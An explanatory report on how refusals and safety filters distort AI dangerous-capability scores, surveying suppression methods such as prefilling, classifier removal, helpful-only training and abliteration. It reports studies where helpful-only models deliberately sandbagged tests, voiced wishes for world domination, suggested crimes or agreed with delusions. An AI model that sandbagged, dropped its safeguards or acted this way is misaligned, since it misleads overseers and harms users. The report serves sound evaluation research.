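# Reporting AI capability evaluations when refusals have been suppressed

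## What does a refusal do to a capability score?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, computer code and other output in response to written requests. Developers train most of them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Declining all or part of a request is called a refusal, and training a model to do this is called refusal training. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate systems that read the request or the reply and block it if it looks harmful. Refusal training and classifiers are both safeguards, a term for any measure against misuse, including monitoring and account bans.

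Developers and governments also want to know how much harm a model could help someone do, so they run dangerous-capability evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes these as regular tests of AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to chemical and biological misuse. Other evaluations cover cyberattacks or the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies publish the results in system cards and base important claims about risk on them.

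A low capability score may mean that the model cannot do the task, that its safeguards led it to refuse, or that the evaluator put too little effort into bringing out its full ability (called elicitation). McCaslin and colleagues point out that published reports can leave readers unable to tell which. Evaluators therefore also test models with their refusals reduced or removed (called refusal suppression).

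Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry but declines 70 of the 100, regardless of whether it knows the answers. An evaluator who marks every declined question as wrong will report a score of about 24, and a reader who treats that score as a measure of the model's knowledge will underestimate it by more than a factor of three.

### Why a refused item usually counts as a failure

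Most scoring rules mark refusals as wrong, often without anyone having decided that they should. A grader compares the model's output with a reference answer, and a refusal contains no answer to match, so it scores zero unless the evaluator writes a special rule.

A benchmark may also count refusals as failures deliberately. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 harmless tasks that required them to predict how a simulated environment, such as a code base, an office tool or a game, would respond to an action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced no usable answer to 41.36% of the items because Anthropic's filters stopped the response. *GlobeBench* scored these items as failures, on the ground that a simulator that declines to respond is of no use to anyone who needs one. Under that rule, the model scored 26.35% and came third. It passed 44.93% of the items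 that the filters let through.

The higher figure is not a reliable measure of the model's true ability. Saban and colleagues warn against comparing it with other models' scores, because it depends on which items got an answer. In their data on an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, the filters stopped 72.6% of items with a long relevant history and 40.7% of those with a short one. Every model in the study did worse on the long ones, so the items that remained were probably easier than the whole test. The lower figure is also misleading. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model on which the filters stopped nothing, scored 20.04%, while Opus 5 scored 15.93% with nearly two thirds of its items blocked. Someone who looked only at the ranking would conclude that Anthropic's newer model was worse at the task, but the blocks are a likelier explanation for its lower score.

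In *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of the stages of a simulated break-in, researchers reran each refused item with the same input and did not count the refusal against the model's capability. Rerunning works when refusals are rare and somewhat random, but it doesn't help when a model declines the same item every time.

### Ability, willingness and product behaviour

The choice of scoring rule involves three questions that a single number can easily conflate. The first is about ability, or what the model can do if it tries. The second is about willingness, or what the model will do when asked. The third is about the product, meaning the model together with its classifiers and other safeguards, and what reaches the user. A model may be able to do a task but refuse, or it may answer and have a classifier block the answer.

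Evaluators have separate tests for a model's compliance and its knowledge. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, measures how readily a model complies with malicious requests and how well its safeguards hold. Scale AI contrasts it with WMDP and VCT, which test knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A refusal is a result the evaluator wants to count in a test like *Fortress*, but it is missing data in a knowledge test. A knowledge score from a model that refuses is therefore misleading if the evaluator treats it as a measure of what the model knows.

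*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. Tests of a single ability should rank models in roughly the same order, but the average rank correlation across the eight tests with reliable scores was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. Models refused some of the tasks, mostly those that called for manipulation, and these refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter.

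The three researchers distinguish between scoring a refusal as zero, which describes the model as deployed, and leaving refusals out, which describes the model when it complies. They found no common protocol. Of the seven academic studies whose tests they adapted, five do not mention refusals, one counts them as failed outputs, and one measures them as a separate safety outcome. So anyone who compares persuasion scores across that literature is partly comparing unstated decisions about refusals. But most of the disagreement remained after the researchers took refusals out, so refusals are not the only thing that distorts capability scores.

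Refusals can also hide an ability so completely that a test yields no information about it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments that deleted selected parameters from models to see which abilities would survive. Some of the altered models then declined almost everything that touched on harmful content, even requests to recognise it or to explain why it was harmful. Nobody could tell from these refusals whether the models had lost the ability to recognise and explain harmful content or still had it behind what the paper calls a "refusal gate".

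### Refusals, partial answers and blocks

So far a refusal has looked like a yes-or-no matter. In practice a good deal lies between a full answer and a flat no. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models and sorted the replies into five classes:

- compliance;
- partial compliance, where the model does the task but leaves out substantive elements and hedges;
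- indirect refusal, where it deflects or does a narrower task;
- direct refusal;
- non-response, such as text that is off the subject or cut short for reasons unrelated to safety.

Direct refusals made up 29.1% of the replies, indirect refusals 1.1%, and partial compliance 15.8%. The refusal rate for the same replies is therefore about 30% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47% if partial answers and non-responses are included.

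Graders differ on what counts as a refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its automated judge to count a partial answer as compliance if it includes harmful details, and to count a reply that offers only safety warnings or a legal alternative as a refusal. This rule is sensible for a study of willingness, where the concern is whether the model disclosed anything harmful. It is less helpful for a study of ability, because a partial answer may earn partial credit or none, and the missing part may reflect either caution or a lack of capability.

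A model's explanation for refusing does not establish whether it could have done the task. Weidener and colleagues record some refusals in which the model says it *cannot* do the task, rather than that it *should not*. A claim of inability may be true, or it may be a polite way of declining. A model may also give a deliberately wrong answer that looks compliant, and a count of refusals will not include it.

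A block is different because it happens outside the model. A classifier, or the provider that serves the model over the internet, stops the exchange, and the user receives an error, an empty reply or a fragment. The model may have been willing to answer, and the block is not evidence either way about whether it was able to. Blocks can usually be identified because the provider attaches a code to each response that gives the reason it ended, and one such code marks a content filter. Saban and colleagues used only this code, not the wording of the replies. They counted 3,696 blocks, all on four Claude models, and for 99.4% of them Anthropic's stated reason was its restrictions on harmful cyber content. They separately counted 90 responses that were empty or had failed for other reasons, mostly because the model used up its whole output allowance without producing an answer. Those 90 may well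 be failures of ability.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, makes the same separation in its Safety Index, which ranks models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company's article launching the index in December, discusses refusals at the provider's interface separately from refusals by the model. The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, where both kinds can occur. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, on its own machines without safety classifiers, so any refusal there must come from the model.

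When evaluators count filter blocks and the model's own refusals together, the score doesn't show which one stopped a request. Weidener and colleagues also gave the models 15 prompts so plainly harmful that any well-aligned model should refuse them. The four Claude models scored 100%, but every refusal was a block by a filter. The result shows that the product stopped these prompts. It doesn't show whether the models would have refused them without the filter.

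Refusals affect scores even more in tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, checks for refusals in both the model's text and the provider's filter code, and a single detection that reaches the agent's control loop ends the attempt. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a refused attempt still counts as a failure. An agent that completes nine of ten steps correctly and refuses the last may therefore score the same as one that could not start.

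### Harmful questions and harmless proxies

How much refusals affect a score depends on what the test asks. Developers train models to decline questions that openly request help with something dangerous, so a score on such questions may reflect refusal training more than knowledge. Many evaluators instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that draw on the same skill, such as finding a planted flaw in a practice program. Because these tasks are harmless, models are unlikely to refuse them.

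*RefusalBench* provides the best evidence that the appearance of danger drives refusals. Weidener and colleagues wrote its prompts in sets of three that pose the same design task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. Pooled over the models, refusals rose with each step up in apparent risk, though the difficulty of the request hardly changed. *PentestEval* shows a similar pattern within one chain of tasks. It reports 6 refusals in 648 runs of the stages where the model writes or revises attack code, and none in the stages where it gathers weaknesses, filters them or chooses between attacks. Refusals were too rare to have much effect on the score.

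But a classifier can block a task even when it is harmless. Anthropic's filters stopped between 41% and 80% of the harmless *GlobeBench* items, depending on the model. According to Saban and colleagues, these filters work with a safety margin and can catch ordinary IT administration. For Claude Fable 5.1, they stopped 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. The sixteen other models in the study had no items blocked. Evaluators who use a proxy task therefore still have to count refusals for each model and each subject. They must also argue that success on the harmless proxy carries over to the harmful task.

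### Four configurations

Evaluators need different versions of the system to measure ability, willingness and product behaviour. They mostly use four configurations.

| Configuration | What the evaluator tests | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | The model as users get it, with all safeguards on | What does the product let through? |
| Classifiers off | The model with its refusal training but without the separate blocking systems | What is the model itself willing to do? |
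| Refusals suppressed | The model without classifiers and with its own refusals reduced or removed | What can the model do? |
| Refusals suppressed plus extra training in the tested field | The same, after further training on material from the field | What could a skilled group turn the model into? |

The deployed score applies to someone who asks through the ordinary interface and doesn't try to get around a refusal. It can quickly go out of date. McCaslin and colleagues cite the criticism that reporting only results with safeguards on makes a company's models look less dangerous than they would be once users find jailbreaks (ways of wording or arranging a request that get past the safeguards).

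Turning the classifiers off isolates the effect of refusal training. This is also the normal setup for an open-weight model, since whoever downloads it doesn't have to run a classifier alongside it. The Safety Index therefore compares closed models as deployed with open-weight models whose classifiers are off. Artificial Analysis justifies this as a simulation of how a motivated actor could engage with each model, which seems fair for a ranking of what people can get hold of. However, the ranking is not a comparison of how readily the models themselves comply.

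A score measured with refusals suppressed comes closest to the model's ability, and evaluators use it to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The model tested may be a helpful-only version, which its developer either trained to comply with every request or never trained to refuse. It may also be a finished model that the evaluator has altered or prompted to stop refusing. Either kind of model will still score below its ability if it has poor tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt.

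Extra training in the tested field goes further than suppressing refusals, because it may give the model new knowledge or skill. The score then applies to a system that somebody could build from the model, not the one the developer released. This is the relevant figure when outsiders can get the parameters, through open release or theft, and have the data and expertise to continue the training. For a model whose parameters stay secret, it is closer to an upper bound.

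## How do evaluators suppress refusals?

Evaluators can suppress refusals by changing the request, the reply, the filters around the model or the model itself. Methods that act closer to the model require more access, and no method removes every kind of refusal.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | Refusals it leaves in place | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating refused items | Nothing; the model gets another attempt | Ordinary use | Refusals that recur every time, and most classifier blocks | Benchmark builders and outside testers |
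| Rewording or framing the task | The request | Ordinary use | Refusals of content that looks dangerous in any wording, and many classifier blocks | Developers and outside testers |
| Starting the answer for the model | The opening of the reply | The parameters, or an interface that accepts a half-written reply | Refusals that come later in the answer, and classifier blocks | Mostly academic researchers |
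| Switching off classifiers | The product around the model | The developer's cooperation, or the parameters | All of the model's own refusals | Developers and customers they approve |
| Training a helpful-only version | The model's parameters | The developer's cooperation, or the parameters and the means to train them | Refusals learned from ordinary text, and replies that a task is unclear or impossible | Developers and testers they choose |
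| Intervening on internal activity linked to refusal | The model's internal state while it runs, or selected parameters | The parameters | Refusals that have a different internal source | Mostly academic researchers, on open-weight models |

### Working through the ordinary interface

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a request that a model declines once may succeed on the next attempt. *PentestEval* relied on this when it reran refused items. If attempts are independent, a model that declines an item half the time will decline it five times in a row in only about 3% of cases, but a model that declines it 99% of the time will do so in about 95%. Rerunning therefore removes most borderline refusals but few firm ones, and refusals on the most dangerous items are likely to be firm.

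General benchmarks retry questions mainly to get past technical faults. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 retries of a failed call, after which staff review the question by hand. If every available interface to a closed model blocks a question, the company accepts that the model's score may fall, and considers the effect immaterial. That may be fair for a broad index of office work, coding and science, but it would not be for a test of dangerous chemistry, where most of the questions could be blocked.

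Evaluators can reword a prompt to change how the model interprets the request, for example by stating the purpose of the test or removing alarming terms that the task doesn't need. This is likely to help, since the apparent danger of the target drove refusals in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design prompts. Developers also revise prompts for reasons unrelated to refusals. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, staff studied failed runs on tests of biological and other weapons risks and wrote new prompts to address the failures. Such a revision might fix either a misunderstood instruction or a refusal. The new wording must not change the task itself, and a classifier that reads the request may still block it.

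An evaluator can start the model's answer by writing the opening of a willing reply. The model will often continue willingly, because it produces its reply one fragment at a time and each fragment depends on the text so far. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this, but a company that serves a model over the internet can decline to accept partly written replies. Even where the method is available, the model may go back to refusing after the supplied opening.

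### Switching off the classifiers

Switching off the classifiers removes only the blocks, and developers can do it at any time. In November 2026 Anthropic published results on its CVE Rediscovery benchmark, in which models try to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% "with safeguards disabled". That phrase could mean that Anthropic only turned off the classifiers, or that it also used a version without refusal training. To compare the 81.3% with a result from elsewhere, a reader would need to know which it was.

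Some customers can also get a model with fewer blocks. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with additional safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. The 5.2 versions are split the same way, and Help Net Security reports that organisations can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A tester with access to both configurations could run the same items on each and attribute most of the difference in results to the safeguards. But Mythos may still decline requests even without those safeguards, so on this description it is not a helpful-only model.

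Most outside evaluators had access only to Fable 5. When its filters flagged an item, the evaluator could score the item as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a choice between a "pure" and a "practical" evaluation. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before its launch, recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Substitution fills in the missing answers but doesn't suppress any refusals. The resulting score combines the two models' answers and doesn't measure what Fable 5 can do on the blocked items. Independent testers could not run those items on Mythos 5 either, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

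### Helpful-only models and the advantage of developers

A helpful-only model avoids most of these problems. Anthropic says it removed "safeguards and other harmlessness training" from its helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6. It tested several snapshots (copies saved at various points in training) of these versions, several snapshots with safety training, and the final release candidate. For each automated test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, it reported the highest score from any snapshot.

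This is a cautious rule for judging danger, since a refusal in one version can't hide an ability that shows up in another. But readers learn less from it about refusals, because the best score might come from a helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic used "when necessary" to avoid them, or from one with full safety training. Snapshots also differ for reasons other than refusals. Some did better on weapons-related tests, and others on cyber tasks or autonomous work.

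Tests that involve people take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot rather than on the model it released. These tests were red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Anthropic bases its claim that the two models had comparable abilities on their similar scores in the automated tests.

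A result from July 2026 shows what testing a helpful-only version can add. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign without human help. The fully trained model refused, so its response didn't show whether it was capable of the task. The helpful-only version did not refuse, but it still fell well below the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own.

Developers can run such tests because they control the training. They can keep a snapshot from before the safety training, or train a separate branch of the model to comply. Outsiders who use a closed model through its public interface have neither its parameters nor its earlier snapshots, and developers have an obvious reason not to hand out a capable model that will help with anything. Outsiders can train the refusals out of an open-weight model themselves, but the result depends on their data and skill,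 and it may differ from the helpful-only model that the developer tested.

A gap between a developer's score and an outside group's score is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer reports 70% on a test of virology knowledge and an outside group reports 45% for the same model. The outside group may have gotten more refusals, written worse prompts or used a different snapshot, and the gap alone doesn't show which. Scores for two developers' "helpful-only" models are also hard to compare, because the term describes a goal and each company chooses its own way of reaching it.

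Even testers invited by the developer may not get the version that users get. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do) and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. When judging danger, testing a stronger version is a safer error than testing a weaker one. But it would still make a comparison with the deployed score unreliable, since part of the difference would come from the change of version.

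### Refusal has more than one source inside the model

Evaluators who have a model's parameters can also look for patterns in its internal activity that accompany refusal, and weaken them while the model runs. These patterns occur in the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes a request. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single pattern, which they called a direction, largely controlled refusal in the models they studied. Weakening it made the models comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For a time this suggested that one adjustment could remove refusal.

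That picture was too simple. In February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied a wider range of replies in which a model doesn't do what the user asked, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They assembled eleven sets of prompts. Some asked for help with crimes or for hate speech, and others asked for professional advice, left out necessary information, or assumed that the model had a body or tools it didn't have. One set consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The researchers found a separate direction for each set, and many of the directions were very different from each other.

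Strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more for every sort of reason, whether or not the request was harmful. Weakening them was more selective. When the researchers suppressed the direction tied to safety, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the sets about missing information, missing abilities and the model's supposed human traits. An intervention targeting what all eleven sets had in common turned between 70% and 87% of refused prompts into non-refusals, depending on the model, which was more than any direction taken from a single set achieved on the same prompts. Joad and colleagues attribute the pattern to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, together with a long tail of features that belong to one or a few kinds.

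A suppression method can look complete on one set of prompts and fail on another. A model that no longer declines openly harmful requests may still respond to a test item with a statement that the question lacks detail or that it has no means of doing the task. A grader would probably mark that reply as a failure of ability, and would sometimes be right. The model may really be unable to operate laboratory equipment, for example, and if forced to answer it would make something up. In other cases the evaluator can supply the missing detail and try again. The sensible course is to count the leftover refusals on the test itself, sort them by their stated reason and check a sample by hand.

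Joad and colleagues studied three open-weight models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They make no claim about much larger models, and the findings may not carry over to them because their internal mechanisms may be richer or more redundant.

They also cite earlier work showing that base models, which have had no training as assistants, already refuse many requests. A developer that gives a helpful-only model no refusal training may therefore still get some refusals, and has to test for them.

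### Is the ability hidden or lost?

A model may still fail after its refusals have been suppressed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, an April 2026 study, shows how to find out what such a failure means. The researchers deleted a tiny share of the parameters, those that mattered most for writing harmful answers, and the altered models declined almost everything to do with harm.

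The researchers got past the "refusal gate" by starting the answers for the models. The models' abilities to detect harmful content and explain the harm proved largely intact, so the refusals had been hiding them. But the models remained badly impaired at writing harmful content even after the researchers bypassed refusal, and models that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text. The scoring helped reveal this because replies earned little credit for not refusing unless they also contained specific, relevant information.

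The altered models regained most of their lost ability to write harmful content when the researchers trained them further on harmful examples. They conclude that the deletion had damaged the means of producing harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place. The recovery was incomplete, and some retrained models imitated the form of a harmful answer without any usable substance. Some of the regained ability may also have come from the further training itself, which can teach a model something new.

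If a model scores low after an evaluator suppresses its refusals, the score is evidence that the model can't do the task in its present state, with the prompts and tools it had. The score is much weaker evidence about what the model could do after modest further training, which anyone who has the parameters can try.

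## Does suppressing refusals change the ability being measured?

When a model scores higher after an evaluator suppresses its refusals, the increase may only partly reflect what the model already knew. Any further training can teach it things it didn't know before. The method can also damage the model, so that it answers more questions but less well.

The model in the earlier example declines 70 of 100 chemistry questions and gets 24 of the other 30 right. Suppose an evaluator removes every refusal and the score rises to 60. If the model could originally answer 80 of the questions, the method recovered many of those answers but made the model lose the ability to answer 20. The score would also fit a model that could originally answer exactly 60, if the refused questions were harder than the rest, or one that could answer 50 and learned 10 more from the training that removed its refusals.

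Refusals never affected the 30 questions that the model answered from the start. If the original model got 24 of them right and the altered version gets only 18, the method has probably done damage. But these questions are likely to be the ones that look least dangerous, and the damage may be worse on the others.

### Planting refusals on questions with known scores

It is hard to measure how much a method of suppressing refusals reduces a model's ability on truly dangerous questions. Outsiders can seldom compare the model with a version that never refused, and judging whether a weapon design would work takes an expert. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using questions that models normally answer and that are easy to mark: grade-school maths problems, competition maths, and multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP. The researchers measured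 each model's accuracy, made it refuse the same questions, and then applied eight jailbreaks to see how much of the original accuracy came back.

The researchers gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject, and trained others further on examples of refusals. The instruction made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the grade-school maths problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own refusal training and reworded the maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. The model refused 92.8% of them.

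They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered. Otherwise, a jailbreak that often fails to get an answer would seem to make the model less capable. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

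The jailbreak that reduced accuracy most used a second language model to keep rewriting the request until the first one answered. It cut maths accuracy by up to 92% in relative terms. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves about 94% of the grade-school problems, but after this jailbreak it solved fewer than one in ten of those it answered. The rewriting may have caused part of the loss by obscuring the question.

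Other methods did little damage to the ability being measured. Cancelling the planted instruction with a second instruction had no effect on accuracy, so the model still had the ability while it was refusing. The models the researchers had trained to refuse questions on one subject also did about as well as before on unrelated subjects.

A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%. The loss wasn't consistently smaller for larger models or consistently greater on harder problems. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method preserves accuracy just because it removes nearly all refusals or because the model is very capable.

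Rewording a problem to look dangerous might make it harder even without a jailbreak. To allow for this, Nikolić and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each dangerous-looking problem, replacing bombs and drugs with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model could solve. In one pair, the model correctly calculated a 20-kilogram difference between two workers' earnings from cargo shipments. When the cargo was contraband and a jailbreak had bypassed the refusal, the model divided the shipments incorrectly between pay rates and answered 7.

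Planted refusals may be shallower than those from a developer's full refusal training, and the models are from 2024. Further training largely preserved accuracy, but the researchers had retrained the models on correct answers in the same subjects they then tested, so some of that accuracy may have been new learning that made up for damage. An evaluator can reduce this risk by leaving the tested field out of the training data, or check for it by giving the same training to a version of the model that doesn't refuse and seeing whether its score rises too.

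### Losses in long reasoning

Methods that act on the model's internal activity can do a different kind of damage. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) removed a refusal direction from the internal activity of four open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

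The researchers ran three harmless reasoning tests before and after suppressing refusals: AIME 2025 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (mixed reasoning puzzles). With two exceptions, the altered models did worse, typically losing 5% to 30% of their original score, so a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 57% and 42%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so some individual losses could be chance, but losses in nearly every comparison are hard to explain that way.

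Earlier work found that suppressing refusals caused very little loss of ability in models without a chain of thought. Whether such a model refuses is determined by the time it writes its first words, whereas in a reasoning model it can be determined at any point in a long chain. When Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several chains for the same prompt, whether the model refused often depended on which chain it had written. They suggest that refusal and general reasoning are partly entangled in these models. Long reasoning also gives small errors more chances to build up.

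One variant of the intervention left 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses to a set of harmful prompts unfinished, compared with 2.4% before. Some chains of thought looped and others turned into gibberish. The finished responses were highly compliant, so scoring only those would make the method look very effective, but marking every unfinished response as a failure would attribute to the model damage that the method caused. The benchmark losses were measured with a milder variant, which left 4.1% of responses unfinished, so such frequent breakdowns probably don't account for them.

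All four models are small by current standards, and the losses may depend on the method as much as on the type of model. OpenAI, for example, reports that gpt-oss kept its general ability after the company trained it not to refuse.

### When general ability survives

In several other models, the damage was too small to detect. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Five scores changed by 0.7 points or less. The sixth, for Qwen3-32B, fell by 2.1 points, which could still be chance on 1,000 questions.

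The researchers also removed a randomly chosen direction from each model, which changed the scores by at most 0.6 points. This comparison shows the effect of a similar disturbance unrelated to refusal. If both versions had lost ten points, the disturbance itself would have been the likely cause. If only the version without refusals had lost them, refusal and general ability would probably share some internal features.

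But the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so the test could not detect damage to long reasoning. Qwen3-8B, which Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied, gained 0.7 points on the test.

Other results show that a stable score on a general test such as MMLU can wrongly suggest that suppressing refusals did almost no harm. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports that one small model lost 18.8 points on grade-school maths but only about 1.6 on MMLU, while other combinations of model and method barely changed. In a forum test, *what does abliteration actually cost*, an altered Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.66 points on MMLU but between 5.75 and 6.87 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. The forum result comes from one amateur test of one model, but it fits the same pattern.

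### Side effects of helpful-only training

Training that removes refusals can also change a model's behaviour in ways a knowledge test won't show. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, looked at five models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusal direction removed.

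Some of the side effects could directly lower a capability score. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests, and so did helpful-only Opus 4.5 to a lesser extent.

Helpful-only Opus 4.5 was also much more prone to sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would hinder that goal. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise in its chain of thought, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

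Most capability benchmarks don't give a model a reason to fail, so this tendency may have little effect on them. It is a bigger concern in agent tests, which often assign the model a role and a goal and let it read files about its situation.

Most of the models also agreed with users who expressed delusions. This could lower their scores on tasks where the right response is to reject a false premise, such as a flawed laboratory procedure.

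The Qwen-based models show that a model can stop refusing and still withhold information it has learned. Qwen models are trained not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The altered Qwen3.5 no longer declined these questions, but its answers often strongly favoured the party, especially in Chinese. Jinx still declined some and gave slanted answers to others. A test that counts refusals would score a slanted answer as compliance, while a knowledge test would score it as ignorance.

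The study also found that some models were misaligned, giving harmful answers or expressing dangerous aims when asked harmless questions. Jinx was the worst, suggesting crimes to users and expressing a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such responses far less often, and the wishes it expressed were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. OpenAI had seen a related problem in a helpful-only GPT-4o it used for internal evaluations. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that model recommended suicide to users unprompted, and further training on harmless human data made the problem worse.

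The developers of most of these models had not published their training methods, so the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They rewarded compliance with harmful requests and mixed in maths problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models showed many of the same faults. When the researchers used the same amount of harmless data instead, they saw no flagrant misalignment, so the examples of harmful compliance, rather than further training itself, were probably responsible.

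They then tried character training, which teaches a model a consistent account of what it is and why it acts as it does. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only model, trained the models on questions about it, and also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on it. This reduced the misalignment and the censorship, and the models became better at refusing when a standing instruction told them to. Earlier models had often disowned their harmful answers when asked about them, and the character-trained models expressed less regret. Without an instruction to refuse, the character-trained models still complied with harmful requests at a high rate.

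Character training did not stop the models from agreeing with delusions. Training on synthetic documents has an awkward tradeoff for capability evaluators. It gave models the most consistent character, but it also made them more likely to sandbag (underperform on purpose) than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only ones, occasionally even when nobody had given them a goal.

### Changed judgement without a clear loss of skill

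Removing refusals can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with harm. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026), a preregistered study, tested this with a task that the models never refused. ("Abliteration" is the common name for removing a refusal direction from a model's parameters.) Each model played a research director predicting whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the following week. It made five predictions for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks.

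Fafuła compared Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B with altered versions of both across 21,600 decisions. There were no refusals to remove, so any consistent difference between an original and its altered version had to be a side effect of the alteration.

The altered models predicted a rise more often on the same evidence, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The models' average confidence, which they rated from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The same kind of alteration can therefore shift confidence in opposite directions in different models, so an evaluator couldn't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

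A damaged model might make odd predictions because it no longer follows instructions properly. As a capability control, Fafuła checked whether the models still produced the required fields in the right format and with enough detail. The two Qwen versions did equally well on every measure. The altered Gemma did slightly worse, naming a specific event or price that would change its prediction in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the unaltered version. A general failure to follow instructions is therefore unlikely to explain any odd predictions, but the control provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning. The prediction task can't provide that evidence either, because weekly price movements are close to random and none of the models showed any skill at predicting them.

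The study is a single-author draft with only two pairs of models. Of its three preregistered predictions, only the rise in optimism held up as planned. The second concerned very low confidence ratings, but there were almost none to count. The third depended on a list of words that express doubt, which Fafuła finalized only after the run.

Fafuła also found that the first run of altered Gemma had used an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so he threw out the results and repeated the run. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed in different ways, and its main finding disappeared once he used matching versions. Faults like these can easily be mistaken for damage from refusal suppression, so evaluators should check that both versions receive the same text and run at the same numerical precision.

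### Which checks can detect damage?

Evaluators usually run a harmless control benchmark before and after suppressing refusals. If the score falls, the method has probably damaged the model, and the score on the test of dangerous capabilities is likely to be too low as well.

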